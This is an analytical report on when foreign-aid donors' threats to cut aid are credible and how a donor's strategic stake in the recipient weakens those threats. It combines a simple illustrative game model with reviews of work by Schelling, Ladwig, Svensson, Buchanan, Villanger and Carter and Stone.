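# When threats to withhold aid are believed, and how the donor's own stake weakens them

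## What a conditional aid threat is and why it may not be believed

A conditional aid threat is one government's warning to another that it will reduce or end aid unless the recipient takes a specific action, such as holding an election or dismissing a general. Donors make these threats fairly often, and recipients often ignore them, possibly because the donor needs the recipient too much to carry them out. The political scientist Walter Ladwig gave an example in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), an interview about his research on American aid to El Salvador. If a U.S. president says on television that a government's survival is a vital national interest, Ladwig pointed out, that government will probably not believe the president's later warning that its aid will end unless it makes a reform.

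The president may have to threaten a government that is fighting the same enemy because the two can want quite different things from the fight. Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, explained that governments under attack by insurgents resist the reforms Washington prescribes because those reforms would undermine their own power. Ladwig (2009), in an earlier conference draft titled *Assisting Counterinsurgents*, noted that land reform or an end to patronage can look as dangerous to a ruling elite as the insurgency. Because the donor is asking for so much, the recipient wants to know what will really happen if it refuses.

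### The terms

The donor gives the aid and makes the threat, and the recipient is the government that receives both. *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions* (Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry, 2024), a review of research, uses an old definition of foreign aid as the transfer of money, goods and services from one nation to another. It distinguishes a suspension, which the donor may later lift, from a withdrawal, which is permanent. Scholars generally regard withdrawal as the stronger tool. A donor that only suspends aid shows some reluctance to break off relations, and the recipient may guess that the aid will resume whether or not it meets the conditions.

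The donor's stake is what the donor would lose if the recipient collapsed, defected to a rival or stopped performing. This stake can be much larger or smaller than the aid budget suggests. For example, a donor might spend very little on a government whose airfield it could not replace.

Leverage is the donor's ability to get the recipient to act in ways it would not otherwise choose. The recipient's dependence on the donor's money does not guarantee leverage. Ladwig reported that American officials throughout the Cold War kept expecting dependent recipients to comply, and that the historical record gives little support for this expectation. Dependence varies with the recipient's outside option, meaning whatever it could turn to if the relationship ended, such as another patron. Because the donor has needs too, Dalton (2016), in *Smart Conditions*, derives leverage from the donor's and the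 recipient's vulnerability together.

A threat to withhold aid is credible to the extent that the recipient believes the donor would carry it out after a refusal, and effective if it changes the recipient's conduct. A recipient can be certain that the money will stop and still refuse, because another donor is ready to provide the money or because its leaders would lose their jobs over the reform. Cheeseman and colleagues treat these questions separately, asking first when donors are willing to cut aid and then when cuts change anything. They note that authoritarian governments without serious opposition are well placed to resist cuts, and that leaders can sometimes benefit from a cut by presenting it to their citizens as foreign meddling.

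The difference also affects what counts as evidence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that the more certain a threatener is to follow through, the less likely he is to have to. When a threat works perfectly, the donor doesn't cut aid. If donors rarely cut aid, recipients could be taking the threat very seriously, or they could be safely ignoring it, and we can't tell which from the number of cuts alone.

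### Why a costly threat needs a reason behind it

Some threats need no special backing. A shop that promises to match a competitor's price cut may just be announcing what it would do anyway. Schelling distinguished these from threats to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents of wages. Before the other side answers, the threatener wants to be committed, because a believed threat may get him what he wants without his having to carry it out. Once the other side has refused, the threat has failed, and carrying it out brings only damage. If the other side foresees this, it has grounds to refuse. Schelling therefore held that the threatener must rearrange or display his incentives so that the other side can see he would have a reason to follow through after a refusal.

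Whether a threat meets this condition depends on how the donor compares its own two choices after a refusal, stopping the aid or continuing to pay. Showing that the recipient would suffer more than the donor is neither sufficient nor necessary. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may well work if the other driver believes it.

Threats to stop aid are also hard to make because of what they demand. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes someone act. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, because the next move is the opponent's. A compeller usually has to move first, often by starting the punishment and continuing it until the other side gives in, so the punishment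 has to be one the compeller can endure for that long.

Most of the threats discussed here are compellent, because the donor wants a reform that the recipient has not made. Some are instead meant to deter, such as a warning that aid will end if the army seizes power. A demand to stop something already under way, such as killings by the security forces, is closer to compelling on Schelling's account, because the recipient has to change course and the question of a deadline arises at once.

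Without a deadline, the recipient can put off the reform indefinitely, but a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible. The demand itself is often vague. Schelling gave the example of an aid recipient told to eliminate corruption or improve its civil service. The government may try and fail, succeed by luck, or achieve something in between that nobody can judge until much later. Schelling warned that when the limits are unclear, both parties have an interest in avoiding the unpleasant consequences once the moment of decision comes. A donor that would rather not cut aid could therefore conclude that the recipient has made just enough progress.

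Compelling a government to act also hurts its pride more than deterring it does. It can refrain from a coup and say that it never planned one, but if it sacks a general the week after an ultimatum, it has plainly given in. It also needs some assurance that giving in will help, because it gains little if it expects the donor to cut the aid anyway or return next month with a second demand.

### Conditionality, inducement and other kinds of pressure

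Donors can seek influence through aid by conditionality, giving aid only in return for specified conduct, or by inducement, giving it without explicit conditions in the hope that goodwill will bring cooperation. In an interview with Good Authority, Ladwig said that the US military and the Department of Defense tend to favour inducement, which uses plenty of aid to build up the local government's confidence so that it trusts Washington to stand by it through painful reforms. Under conditionality, the donor keeps the relationship more ambiguous, avoiding lavish public praise and not letting the recipient assume that support will always be there. The two approaches also differ in when the donor gives the aid. In his 2009 draft, Ladwig called inducement "persuasion" and conditionality "tough love". He noted that under persuasion the donor gives the reward when the recipient agrees to act, or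 even earlier to win the agreement, while under tough love the recipient has to act first.

There is a sensible case for inducement, since a reward can offset part of the burden that reform places on the recipient, and a government loses less face by accepting a gift than by yielding to a threat. But the American diplomat George Kennan remarked, in a passage that Ladwig quotes, that people who receive favours for long enough start to regard them as rights. More of the same aid then brings very little gratitude, and withdrawing it feels like a punishment. Any condition on aid that the recipient already expects therefore carries an implicit threat, even when the donor phrases it as an offer.

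A donor cannot easily switch from reassuring a local government to threatening to cut its aid, because the earlier reassurance gives that government good reason to doubt the threat. For this reason, in the 2016 interview, Ladwig criticised the advice in the American *Counterinsurgency Field Manual* of 2006 to make strong public statements of support for the local government and continually reaffirm commitment to it.

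A threat to stop aid differs from a fine because carrying it out can hurt the side that imposes it. Whoever collects a fine normally gains from it, so the offender has little reason to doubt that it will be collected. A donor that stops aid saves money but loses whatever the money was buying, which may be worth far more than the savings if the recipient is a vital ally. Most of the harm to the donor is indirect and comes from what happens to the recipient without the aid, whereas trade sanctions hurt the country that imposes them mainly through the lost business of its own firms and customers.

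An unconditional cut differs from a threat because the recipient can do nothing to avert it. Schelling wrote that the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice, and that notice of an unconditional intent to shoot leaves none. A donor that ends a programme purely to save money is not putting pressure on anyone. In practice, motives are mixed. Cheeseman and colleagues cite research which found that British aid officials generally doubted that conditions could force political change abroad, but kept using them partly to reassure a sceptical public at home. A recipient that suspects this may reasonably wonder whether its own conduct has much effect on the donor's decision.

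### The argument in four premises

Ladwig's 2009 draft states the central claim outright. The United States has a strong interest in the ally's success, so withholding aid may hurt the United States itself, which makes the threat doubtful. An ally that knows American officials cannot let it fail is then inclined to resist their reforms. This breaks down into four premises:

1. Stopping aid harms the donor.
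2. The harm grows with the donor's stake in the recipient.
3. The recipient knows this.
4. The donor cannot bind itself in advance to stop the aid.

If all of this is true and the stake is large enough, the recipient can refuse and expect the aid to keep coming. Game theorists would model this as a short sequence of moves that ends with the donor deciding whether to cut the aid or keep paying. But the conclusion is not a law of alliances, because any of the premises can be false. Ladwig himself thought that some critics of American policy went too far in claiming that the structure of these relationships rules out success, since the United States had several times pushed reluctant allies into reforms their elites disliked.

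Stopping aid does not always harm the donor. If the programme is failing, or the recipient has already moved closer to a rival, the donor saves money and gives up little. Stopping aid may even benefit the donor government at home. Cheeseman and colleagues cite a study in which reports of rights abuses in a recipient country reduced public support for aid in the donor country, but an explicit response, such as cutting aid, prevented the drop.

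The same review reports wide agreement that donors generally enforce their conditions less when the recipient matters to them politically or economically, which supports the link between harm and stake. But the harm also depends on how much aid the donor stops. Schelling thought that ending assistance altogether could be so obviously painful to both sides that the recipient would not take the threat seriously. A small reduction for each small misuse of funds, never large enough to leave the recipient helpless, would be easier to believe. The harm also depends on what the donor would gain by continuing to pay. If it has concluded that the unreformed government will lose its war anyway, continued aid only delays the loss and adds to the expense, so even a donor with an enormous stake might have little left to lose by stopping.

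The recipient has to guess at the donor's intentions, and it can guess wrong. Drawing on Glenn Snyder's work on alliances, Ladwig traced bargaining power to each side's dependence on the alliance, its commitment to the alliance and its interest in the issue under dispute, and he stressed that perceived levels matter most. Samuel Huntington, whom he cites, had suggested that a patron's influence over a client falls as its perceived commitment to that client rises. A donor with a great deal at stake might therefore still worry the recipient if it could hide that stake. This is difficult because the donor usually has to deter the recipient's enemies as well, and if it does so with a firm public promise, the recipient also learns that it is safe.

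The remaining problem is that a donor may be unable to bind itself to carrying out its threat. Powell (2019), in *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, names limited commitment as one of the main concerns of recent work on client states and foreign aid, alongside moral hazard (roughly, the temptation to make less effort when someone else bears some of the consequences). Donors do have ways to commit themselves. They can stake their reputation on following through, pass a law, or give the decision to someone who would not be affected by a cut. These arrangements sometimes work and sometimes have loopholes. For instance, a law that lets officials waive its terms in the national interest leaves the choice with people who would rather not cut aid, and the recipient can see this. Schelling found no simple, universal way for persons or nations to commit themselves. He considered it mainly an empirical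 question who can do it, by what means, and whether the other side will notice.

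## A simple game of aid, refusal and cutoff

The four premises fit into a game with three moves. The game is an illustration made for this report. It is cruder than the published models below, and its numbers don't come from a real aid programme.

The donor moves first by demanding a reform and warning that aid will stop if the recipient refuses. The recipient then either makes the reform, in which case the aid continues, or refuses. If it refuses, the donor makes the last move and either cuts the aid or continues it.

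### What the donor does after a refusal

The way to solve a game like this is to start at the end, because the recipient's choice depends on what it expects the donor to do. So take a donor that has just met with a refusal. Four quantities matter to it:

- S is the donor's stake in the recipient.
- p is the added chance of losing that stake if the donor cuts the aid. An ally can fall even with full support, so p counts only the increase.
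- k is the money saved by cutting.
- b is the reputation gained by following through, valued at what it will be worth to the donor in later disputes.

Cutting brings the donor k + b and costs it pS on average. Cutting is therefore rational only if

k + b ≥ pS

and the largest stake at which the threat is credible is (k + b)/p.

This condition does not include how much the donor values the reform, because the recipient has already refused and, in a game with one round, neither cutting nor continuing aid will bring the reform about. Schelling saw this difficulty in threats that would hurt the threatener if carried out.

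Suppose that k = 10, p = 0.2 and b = 0, so the limit is 50. A donor with a stake of 30 expects to lose 6 by cutting aid and saves 10, so it cuts. A donor with a stake of 100 expects to lose 20 and saves the same 10, so it keeps paying, and a recipient that knows this can ignore the threat. If following through also brings the donor a reputation worth 15, the limit rises to 125 and the donor with a stake of 100 would cut aid too.

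The stake matters only in combination with p. A donor with a stake of 1,000 can still credibly threaten to cut aid if doing so adds only one percentage point to the chance of losing the recipient, because the expected loss is then 10, no more than the saving. A donor that has given an ally up for lost can also make a credible threat, because it expects cutting aid to add little to the chance of losing the ally.

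The saving can be much smaller than the aid budget suggests. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, the economist Jakob Svensson (2006) pointed out that aid agencies typically commit money to a country or project first and decide later whether to pay it out, when they usually have no other use for it. In the game, this pushes k towards zero. If k falls from 10 to 2, the limit falls from 50 to 10. Svensson also quotes a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, who observed that unspent money can lead to a smaller allocation the following year. For the officials in charge, k is then negative, and unless they could gain some reputation by refusing, they would keep paying a recipient even if their country had no stake in it.

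This complicates any test of the central claim. Svensson reported data from 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which governments receive money in return for economic reforms. The share of the committed money that donors paid out had no correlation with whether the government had reformed. Donors afraid of losing the recipient would behave like this, but so would officials with a budget to spend. (Svensson's own remedy, which makes recipients compete for a common pool of money, works by raising k.)

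### What the recipient does

The recipient weighs its estimated chance q that the donor will cut aid after a refusal, its loss L from a cutoff, and its loss c from complying. The possible outcomes are as follows, with payoffs measured against the case in which the recipient refuses and the donor keeps paying.

| Outcome | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient complies, aid continues | value of the reform | −c |
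| Recipient refuses, donor continues | 0 | 0 |
| Recipient refuses, donor cuts | k + b − pS | −L |

The recipient loses qL on average by refusing and c by complying, so it complies only if qL is at least c. With L = 40 and c = 10, it complies once q reaches 0.25. A threat can therefore work even if the recipient thinks the donor is probably bluffing.

If the recipient knew all of the donor's numbers, q would be either 0 or 1, so values in between come from uncertainty. Suppose the recipient knows that k = 10, p = 0.2 and b = 0, but thinks the stake is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. The donor would cut if its stake were 50 or less, so q is 50/200, or 0.25, which is just enough. If a speech by the donor's president then convinces the recipient that the stake is at least 100, q drops to zero and the threat is useless, even though the aid and the reform haven't changed.

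Before the speech, a donor whose true stake was 100 could have obtained the reform by bluffing. But a recipient that refuses and sees the aid continue will conclude that the stake is above 50. It will then ignore the next threat as well, unless the donor can show that something has changed.

Even a certain cutoff fails to bring about reform if L is below c. Suppose q is 1 and L is 40, but the reform would cost the recipient's leaders 50 because they expect to lose power over it. They refuse and accept the cutoff. They also refuse if the reform costs only 10 but another patron offers to replace most of the aid, so that L falls to 5. If the donor's stake is 30, it cuts the aid and ends up 4 better off than if it had continued, but it does not get the reform.

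A donor can also lower c by compensating the losers from reform. The model in *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* (1996) predicts that recipients will generally breach conditions without penalty unless someone compensates the losers or the reforms prove effective. The article names Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana as the three African countries where compensation and consistent policies made the donors' recommendations credible. In the game, compensation that lowers c from 10 to 4 lets a threat succeed at q = 0.1. The donor then needs much less credibility, but it has to pay for the compensation.

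L and p will often rise together. Compare the original recipient with a more dependent one that receives the same aid. The dependent recipient would lose 80 from a cutoff rather than 40, and the cutoff would add 0.4 rather than 0.2 to the chance of its collapse. It would comply at q = 0.125, but with b = 0 the donor would now cut only if its stake were 25 or less. Both thresholds are half their original values. Greater dependence gives the recipient more to fear from a cutoff but makes the donor less likely to carry it out, which may help explain why, as Ladwig found, dependence did not guarantee compliance. A partial cut lowers L and p as well as the saving, so whether it is easier to believe depends on how fast each of them falls.

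All of this assumes that aid is safe once the recipient complies. *Commitment Problems and the Audience Costs of Free Aid* (O'Brien-Udry 2019) describes two commitment problems. Donors may be unable to commit to stopping aid, and they sometimes fail to deliver the aid they promised. The paper reports that USAID, the American aid agency, paid out 2 billion dollars less than it committed from 2001 to 2019.

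To add this to the game, let r be the chance that aid stops even after the recipient complies. Refusing then raises the chance of a cutoff by only q − r, and the recipient complies if (q − r)L is at least c. With r = 0.1, q must be at least 0.35 instead of 0.25 for the recipient to comply. Recipients may therefore believe that a donor with a record of stopping aid for its own reasons is capable of a cutoff, yet still see little point in reforming. The gap O'Brien-Udry reports does not show how common this is because, as she acknowledges, some of it may come from donors enforcing their conditions.

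### When a larger stake stops weakening the threat

So far b has been a fixed number. But a donor might expect that cutting aid now will convince the recipient to make later reforms, and that those reforms will protect the very thing the donor has at stake. The gain from following through then grows with the stake. Write it as b = mS, where m is the value of the future reforms as a fraction of the stake. The donor cuts if k + mS is at least pS. As long as m is smaller than p, the largest stake at which the threat is credible is

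k/(p − m)

With k = 10 and p = 0.2 as before, the limit on the donor's stake is 100 when m = 0.1 and 200 when m = 0.15. At m = 0.2 there is no limit, because the donor gains 10 by cutting aid whatever its stake. When m is above 0.2, the central claim reverses, and a larger stake gives the donor a stronger reason to follow through. At m = 0.3, for example, the donor gains 20 by cutting aid if its stake is 100 and 40 if its stake is 300.

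Here p is how much a cutoff endangers the recipient now, and m is roughly how much the later reforms would protect it. Suppose officials are convinced that an ally's army will lose its war unless it stops killing civilians. If they also think that suspending aid would make the army stop without much risk of immediate defeat, their fear of losing the ally is a reason to suspend the aid. Whether a large stake weakens the threat therefore depends on what the donor believes about the recipient's prospects with and without reform, and on whether the recipient knows what the donor believes.

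I'm not aware of any general reason why m should be small, but it has a lot working against it.

Only a recipient that survives the cutoff can carry out the reforms, and they come later. Suppose that the reforms would be worth 0.3 of the stake, that the recipient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a cutoff and would otherwise have been safe, and that the donor halves the reforms' value because they are distant and uncertain. Then m is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.12, and the limit rises from the original 50 to 125. A donor with a stake of 200 still could not make a credible threat. If the donor's reputation affects only other recipients, b does not depend on the stake in this one and is again a fixed number.

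Reputation also matters only if more disputes may follow. Suppose both sides know every number in the game and know which dispute will be their last. In that dispute the donor gains nothing from reputation, so b = 0 and a donor with a stake of 100 keeps paying. Cutting aid in the second-to-last dispute would not change this outcome, so b = 0 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier dispute. Real governments rarely know when their last dispute will be, or each other's exact stakes, so reputation can still have some value. Koboldt's *Rational Samaritans, Strategic Moves, and Rule-Governed Behavior* examines this kind of problem in single and repeated games, including what follows if both sides know each other to be rational.

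### The Samaritan's dilemma

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, an essay first published in 1975, the economist James Buchanan (2025) studied a giver who wants to help someone but also wants that person to make an effort. In what he called the active version, each side ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the giver's ranking first in each cell.

| | Beneficiary works more | Beneficiary works less |
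|---|---|---|
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Giver does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver does better by helping, whatever the beneficiary does. The beneficiary can therefore count on help and works less, which leaves the giver with its second-best outcome. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* shows that the result is the same whichever side moves first. A threat to withhold help would succeed if the beneficiary believed it, but carrying it out against a beneficiary who still refused to work would reduce the giver's payoff from 3 to 1. The donor with a stake of 100 is in the same position.

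In the passive version, the giver would rather not help a beneficiary who is working but cannot bear to refuse one who is not. This game has two stable outcomes. The beneficiary either works without help or gets help and works less. Sescon compares the giver's situation to facing a ransom demand.

An article on the essay in ProMarket, an economics publication, explains that Buchanan's giver helps in order to change the beneficiary's behaviour and gets no pleasure from the giving itself. A giver who enjoyed giving might be content to support someone who made no effort, and would then face no dilemma. Refusing is still painful, because the giver has to watch the beneficiary go hungry. Buchanan's solution was "strategic courage", which means accepting that pain for a while so that the beneficiary starts to work and the giver can then help. This is the reasoning behind m in the game, where a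 loss now leads to better conduct later. Buchanan doubted that many people would show such courage, because he thought they had become too soft and compared only short-term gains and losses.

*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds the giver's altruism to the model explicitly. The dilemma arises only if the giver is altruistic and also dislikes helping someone who does not reciprocate. More altruistic givers are less likely to show strategic courage, so altruism has much the same effect here as the donor's stake does when b is fixed.

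Buchanan's rankings exclude a recipient that would rather lose its aid than reform. His beneficiary prefers working with help (3) to idling without it (1), so it would always work if it were certain that idling would end the help. L is therefore never below c in his game. This ranking may be reasonable for someone deciding how many hours to work, but a government that has to dismiss its generals or break up its supporters' estates could well prefer to lose the aid.

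Sescon objects that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the beneficiary's own effort. He imagines a household that farms a small plot for four hours a day and still goes short of food. If it receives more food than it lacks, it may cut its work to two hours. If it has spare land and receives a small tractor and training, it may work eight. By analogy, a donor that pays for soldiers to replace the recipient's own encourages the recipient to do less, while equipment that is useless without trained local crews might encourage it to do more. In Sescon's data on Philippine households, those that received more gifts and remittances generally worked less, though he found signs of the opposite among the people who worked hardest. The objection weakens Buchanan's argument about effort. It is less help to a donor that disagrees with the recipient about who should hold power, since better equipment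 does not make land reform more attractive to landowners.

### Time inconsistency and Svensson's model

A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but they no longer want to follow it when the time comes. The donor with a stake of 100 does best to announce that aid will stop without reform, but after a refusal it does best to keep paying.

*When is foreign aid policy credible?* (Svensson, 2000) applied this idea to aid for poor countries. *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (Villanger, 2003) summarises the model, in which the donor is altruistic and gives more aid where poverty is worse. Both sides agree that the reforms would benefit the recipient, which would carry out some of them even without a donor. But reducing poverty also reduces the aid, so the recipient has a reason to put off burdensome reforms. The donor then sees that people are still poor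 and pays even though the recipient has not met the conditions.

In his 2006 article, Svensson compared the effect to an implicit tax on policies that help the poor. He repeated a story about a rebel leader who visited part of southern Sudan and found that the people there, who were great farmers, had stopped farming because of relief aid. He took the story from two other authors and it is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of behaviour he had in mind.

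The donor's stake in this model is its concern for poor people. The model leaves out military bases, rival patrons and the fear of losing a war, as well as recipients who think the reforms themselves would hurt them. If altruism is the main obstacle to credible threats, threats should be weakest where people are poorest, but if the main obstacle is strategic need, they should be weakest where the donor most needs an ally, which may be a fairly prosperous country.

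*Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) shows that the recipient reforms more when the donor moves first. If the donor can fix the amount of aid in advance and stick to it, the recipient carries out the full reform, provided that the aid is large enough relative to the cost of reforming. If the donor cannot commit, the recipient chooses its reforms first and the donor then gives whatever seems best in the circumstances. The recipient foresees this and stops short of full reform. As a result, the donor is worse off than with commitment, and the people it wants to help consume less.

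Candel-Sánchez proposes penalising the donor for paying a government that has not fully reformed. The penalty falls to zero when the reform is complete, so in theory the donor never has to pay it. Any such scheme needs somebody with the power to collect the penalty from the donor government, which would be hard to arrange if the donor is a superpower.

Villanger starts from different assumptions and gets the opposite result. His recipient dislikes the conditions, and his donor believes that aid is wasted unless the recipient adopts the right economic policies. With only these two players, the donor would rather withhold the money than give it to a government that has not met the conditions. The recipient knows this and complies. In the game's terms, pS is small, so the threat is credible without any special commitment. Villanger therefore explains why conditions so often fail by adding companies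 that do business with both governments and press the donor to pay. He also cites a bargaining model by Mosley and colleagues in which recipients always fall somewhat short of what they agreed to, which cannot happen when the only choices are to comply or refuse.

These economists were trying to explain a record like the one in a 1992 World Bank review, cited by Villanger, which found that borrowers had met only about half of the Bank's conditions but the Bank had released nearly all of the loans. Altruism could produce such a record as easily as budget pressure or the fear of losing an ally.

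## What makes up the donor's stake, and what cross-country studies find

Donors keep paying governments that break their promises for several reasons, which writers on aid often group together as "strategic importance." The donor may want the recipient's airfield or soldiers, or fear that a rival power will win the recipient over. Its companies may have contracts there, and its aid agency may have a budget to spend and a reputation to protect. But these motives should appear in different countries and at different times, because a rival patron matters only while one exists, and a construction contract can matter in a country with no military value.

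Some of these stakes also give the recipient reverse leverage, which is power over the donor that comes from the donor's fear of losing the recipient. A government with reverse leverage can ignore a threat and also ask for more aid. Villanger (2003), in *Company interests and foreign aid policy*, described how this could have worked in the Cold War. A government would ask one superpower for more money and mention, as if by accident, an interest in the other's ideology. He quotes an American diplomatic history of the years 1964 to 1968, according to which policymakers already wanted African countries to receive enough aid to make the Soviet bloc look less attractive, so a recipient hardly needed to make the threat explicit.

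### Rival patrons and military value

If Western threats to withhold aid were weak because donors feared losing clients to the Soviet Union, the threats should have become more believable after it collapsed. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, looked for this change in sub-Saharan Africa. He reanalysed data from an earlier study that showed aid had a small positive effect on democracy from 1975 to 1997. When he separated the Cold War from the years after it, the effect appeared only in the later period.

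Dunning thought that other scholars' focus on moral hazard had distracted them from the credibility of donors' threats. The timing favours his explanation. A dollar of aid cushioned a bad government about as well in 1995 as in 1985, so moral hazard alone gives no obvious reason for the effect to change when the Cold War ended. But donors' willingness to cut off a useful dictator probably changed a great deal.

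But the end of the Cold War changed more than the donors' stake. African governments also lost an alternative patron, so a cutoff would have hurt them more even if they had always believed the threat. In the game, both the chance of a cutoff and the loss from one went up. Western governments also started to care more about democracy and may have begun to make new demands. A comparison of two periods can't separate these changes, and they could all have contributed to the small effect.

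Comparing recipients within the same period avoids part of this problem. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), a study of 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010, treats the five largest recipients of American military aid in each year as the most strategically important. It then tests whether countries that received more economic aid were less likely to move towards democracy, defined as a rise of at least three points in one year on a scale from −10 to 10. Such moves were rare, with 78 in 1,645 yearly observations during the Cold War and 71 in 1,666 afterwards.

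During the Cold War, more aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change. Afterwards this relationship disappeared for the average recipient but persisted for the five most important ones. The article also reanalyses data from an earlier study by Morrison, who had concluded that aid stabilises governments in much the same way as oil money. In the reanalysis, aid has this effect only before 1989.

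The proposed explanation concerns the form of the aid. A democratic donor would rather pay for things that a dictator would not have bought anyway, such as a vaccination programme he had no interest in. The dictator would rather have money for his own budget, which he can use to stay in power. When the donor badly needs a favour from him, it costs less to buy it with budget money. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, for example, received hundreds of millions of dollars a year while he supported the fight against communists in Angola. On this account, a large stake weakens the donor's bargaining position before anybody makes a threat, because it affects what the recipient can insist on in the original bargain.

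The article tests for this mix of money indirectly, by comparing aid with oil revenue, which a government can usually spend as it likes. Oil revenue was still associated with less democratic change after the Cold War, and the relationship was no different in the strategically important countries, which suggests that donors were varying what they gave. The result for the important recipients needs more caution, because five countries a year from 1993 to 2010 make at most 90 observations, and at the average rate only about four of them would show a move towards democracy.

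### Punishment for votes at the United Nations

Neither of these studies observes a donor deciding whether to punish a recipient. Carter and Stone (2010), in *Sincere or Strategic?*, come closer because of an unusual American law. Since 1985 the State Department has had to report how other countries vote in the UN General Assembly on questions that matter to the United States, and USAID has had to take those votes into account when it pays out aid. Every recipient therefore faces a standing threat, whether or not an ambassador mentions it.

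Their model has nearly the same order of moves as the game in the previous section. A recipient votes with or against the United States, and Washington then decides whether to cut the recipient's aid after a hostile vote or increase it after a friendly one. To identify these cuts and increases, they predicted each country's aid for the year from what Washington had committed and what it had paid the year before. They counted a payment below the predicted range as a punishment and one above it as a reward.

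From 1985 to 2001, recipients opposed the United States without being punished in about 63 per cent of cases, and lost aid after opposing it in about 3 per cent. So roughly one hostile vote in twenty was followed by a cut. Even this may overstate how often votes led to cuts. The aid figures are annual, so a single cut can count as punishment for several votes in the same year, and Washington may have made the cut over a different dispute.

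Recipients behaved as if they had little to fear. The typical recipient voted the other way with a probability of 0.88 when the United States voted no, which it did on nearly three quarters of the important questions. The probability was only 0.03 when the United States voted yes, but nearly everyone supported most of those resolutions.

The pattern of punishment is better evidence of the donor's stake than the total. Compared with a recipient in the middle of the sample, a highly autocratic one was 33 per cent less likely to lose aid for a hostile vote and 63 per cent less likely to gain aid for a friendly one. The gap in punishment between autocracies and democracies was widest among poor countries. Carter and Stone suspect that American officials feared a poor dictatorship would become unstable without the money, and that aid to such governments was paying for long-term goals like military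 bases. If so, these governments are safe from a cutoff because it would hurt them so badly. Carter and Stone present this as a conjecture, since they had no direct measure of what the officials feared.

Poor countries were more likely than richer ones to lose aid after a hostile vote, other things being equal. If donors' compassion were the main obstacle to carrying out threats, as in Svensson's model, one would expect the opposite. The test is imperfect, because a donor may be willing to trim a poor country's aid over a symbolic vote but unable to withhold it during a famine. Still, the result is some evidence that strategic and political motives mattered more than compassion, at least for the United States in this kind of dispute.

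Governments with right-wing leaders were about half as likely as centrist ones to be cut off for a hostile vote. Carter and Stone attribute this to their usefulness on other issues, such as economic reform. A donor's stake can thus include cooperation unrelated to the dispute, and a recipient that helps on most issues may feel free to be difficult on another.

Nicaragua, a poor country that had recently become a democracy, had little protection against losing aid. In 1991 the new conservative government of Violeta Chamorro supported the American position on a resolution about the Middle East peace process, and Washington released additional aid. The following year Nicaragua opposed the United States on every important vote but one, and its aid fell sharply. Similarly, Carter and Stone say Washington punished and rewarded Pakistan more often during its democratic years, from 1988 to 1998,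 than under the autocratic governments before and after. But those years began just as the Cold War was ending, so the type of government wasn't the only thing that had changed.

### Companies with something to lose

A recipient without a base or a powerful neighbour may still be able to hurt the donor through the donor's own companies. Villanger blamed such companies for the failure of aid conditions, and his model shows how a recipient could deliberately recruit them.

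In the simplest version there is one donor, one recipient and one company with its headquarters in the donor's country. The recipient is going to build a power plant and doesn't mind who gets the work. The company is deciding whether to locate some new activities at home or abroad, and the donor government wants them at home. The players then move in this order:

1. The recipient carries out the donor's conditions or ignores them.
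2. The donor pays the aid or withholds it.
3. The company locates its new activities at home or abroad.
4. The recipient awards the contract for the power plant.

The recipient gives the contract to the company unless the donor has withheld aid and the company has stayed at home anyway. In that case, the contract goes to another builder. The recipient loses nothing by following this rule, because any builder will do.

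If the donor withholds the aid, the company can only get the contract by moving its new activities abroad, and it will do so if the contract is worth more to it than the better location. The donor can foresee this. If it cares more about keeping business at home than about its conditions, it pays. The recipient can foresee that too, so it ignores the conditions and gets both the aid and the power plant. The donor pays because refusing would leave it worse off, not because it is altruistic towards the recipient or breaks an earlier resolution.

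Adding a second donor with its own company doesn't make the aid conditions credible. Suppose both donors refuse to pay. The two companies would be better off if they both stayed at home and shared the contract, but each could win all of it by moving abroad if the other stayed. Each therefore moves, whatever the other does. Both donors expect this, so they pay. Switching the aid to a government with a better record doesn't help either, because to the company this is still a refusal.

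The scheme has limits. If very many companies compete for the work, each one's share may be too small to justify moving abroad. And if the plant is cheaper to build when several companies divide the job, leaving one out costs the recipient money, so its threat to withhold a contract stops being believable, just as a donor's threat to withhold aid does when carrying it out would hurt the donor. In Villanger's model the companies then have no reason to press the donor, and the recipient has to meet the conditions.

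This kind of reverse leverage is much less risky for a government than the geopolitical kind, in which it warns that it will collapse or go over to a rival, either of which could ruin it. A government can give a contract to a different builder at very little risk, even when it is not in trouble.

There is little evidence that recipient governments get companies to lobby donors for them. Villanger relies mainly on the economist Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana. Kanbur recalled a steady stream of business people, Ghanaian and foreign, urging him to release a loan with little regard for its conditions. Some had contracts with the government and didn't expect to be paid on time without the money. The Bank released the loan. But the companies were acting in their own interest, with no sign that the government had prompted them, and the World Bank has no home industry to protect.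 The episode fits better with the opening of Villanger's 2004 article, where companies suffer simply because the recipient cancels their contracts when the aid stops.

Carter and Stone found that countries trading heavily with the United States were less likely to lose aid over their votes, as one would expect if commercial interests restrained Washington. But these countries were also less likely to be rewarded. Large trading partners tend to be large countries, whose votes are expensive to buy, and Washington may have left them alone because aid was too small a part of the relationship to justify a dispute.

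### The agency that pays out the money

This report has so far treated the donor as a single actor with a single stake, but the agency that pays out the aid has its own interests. Swedlund (2017), in *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?*, pointed out that an agency faces the budget pressure Svensson described but can also have reasons to stop paying, and that these reasons sometimes prevail even when the recipient is an important ally.

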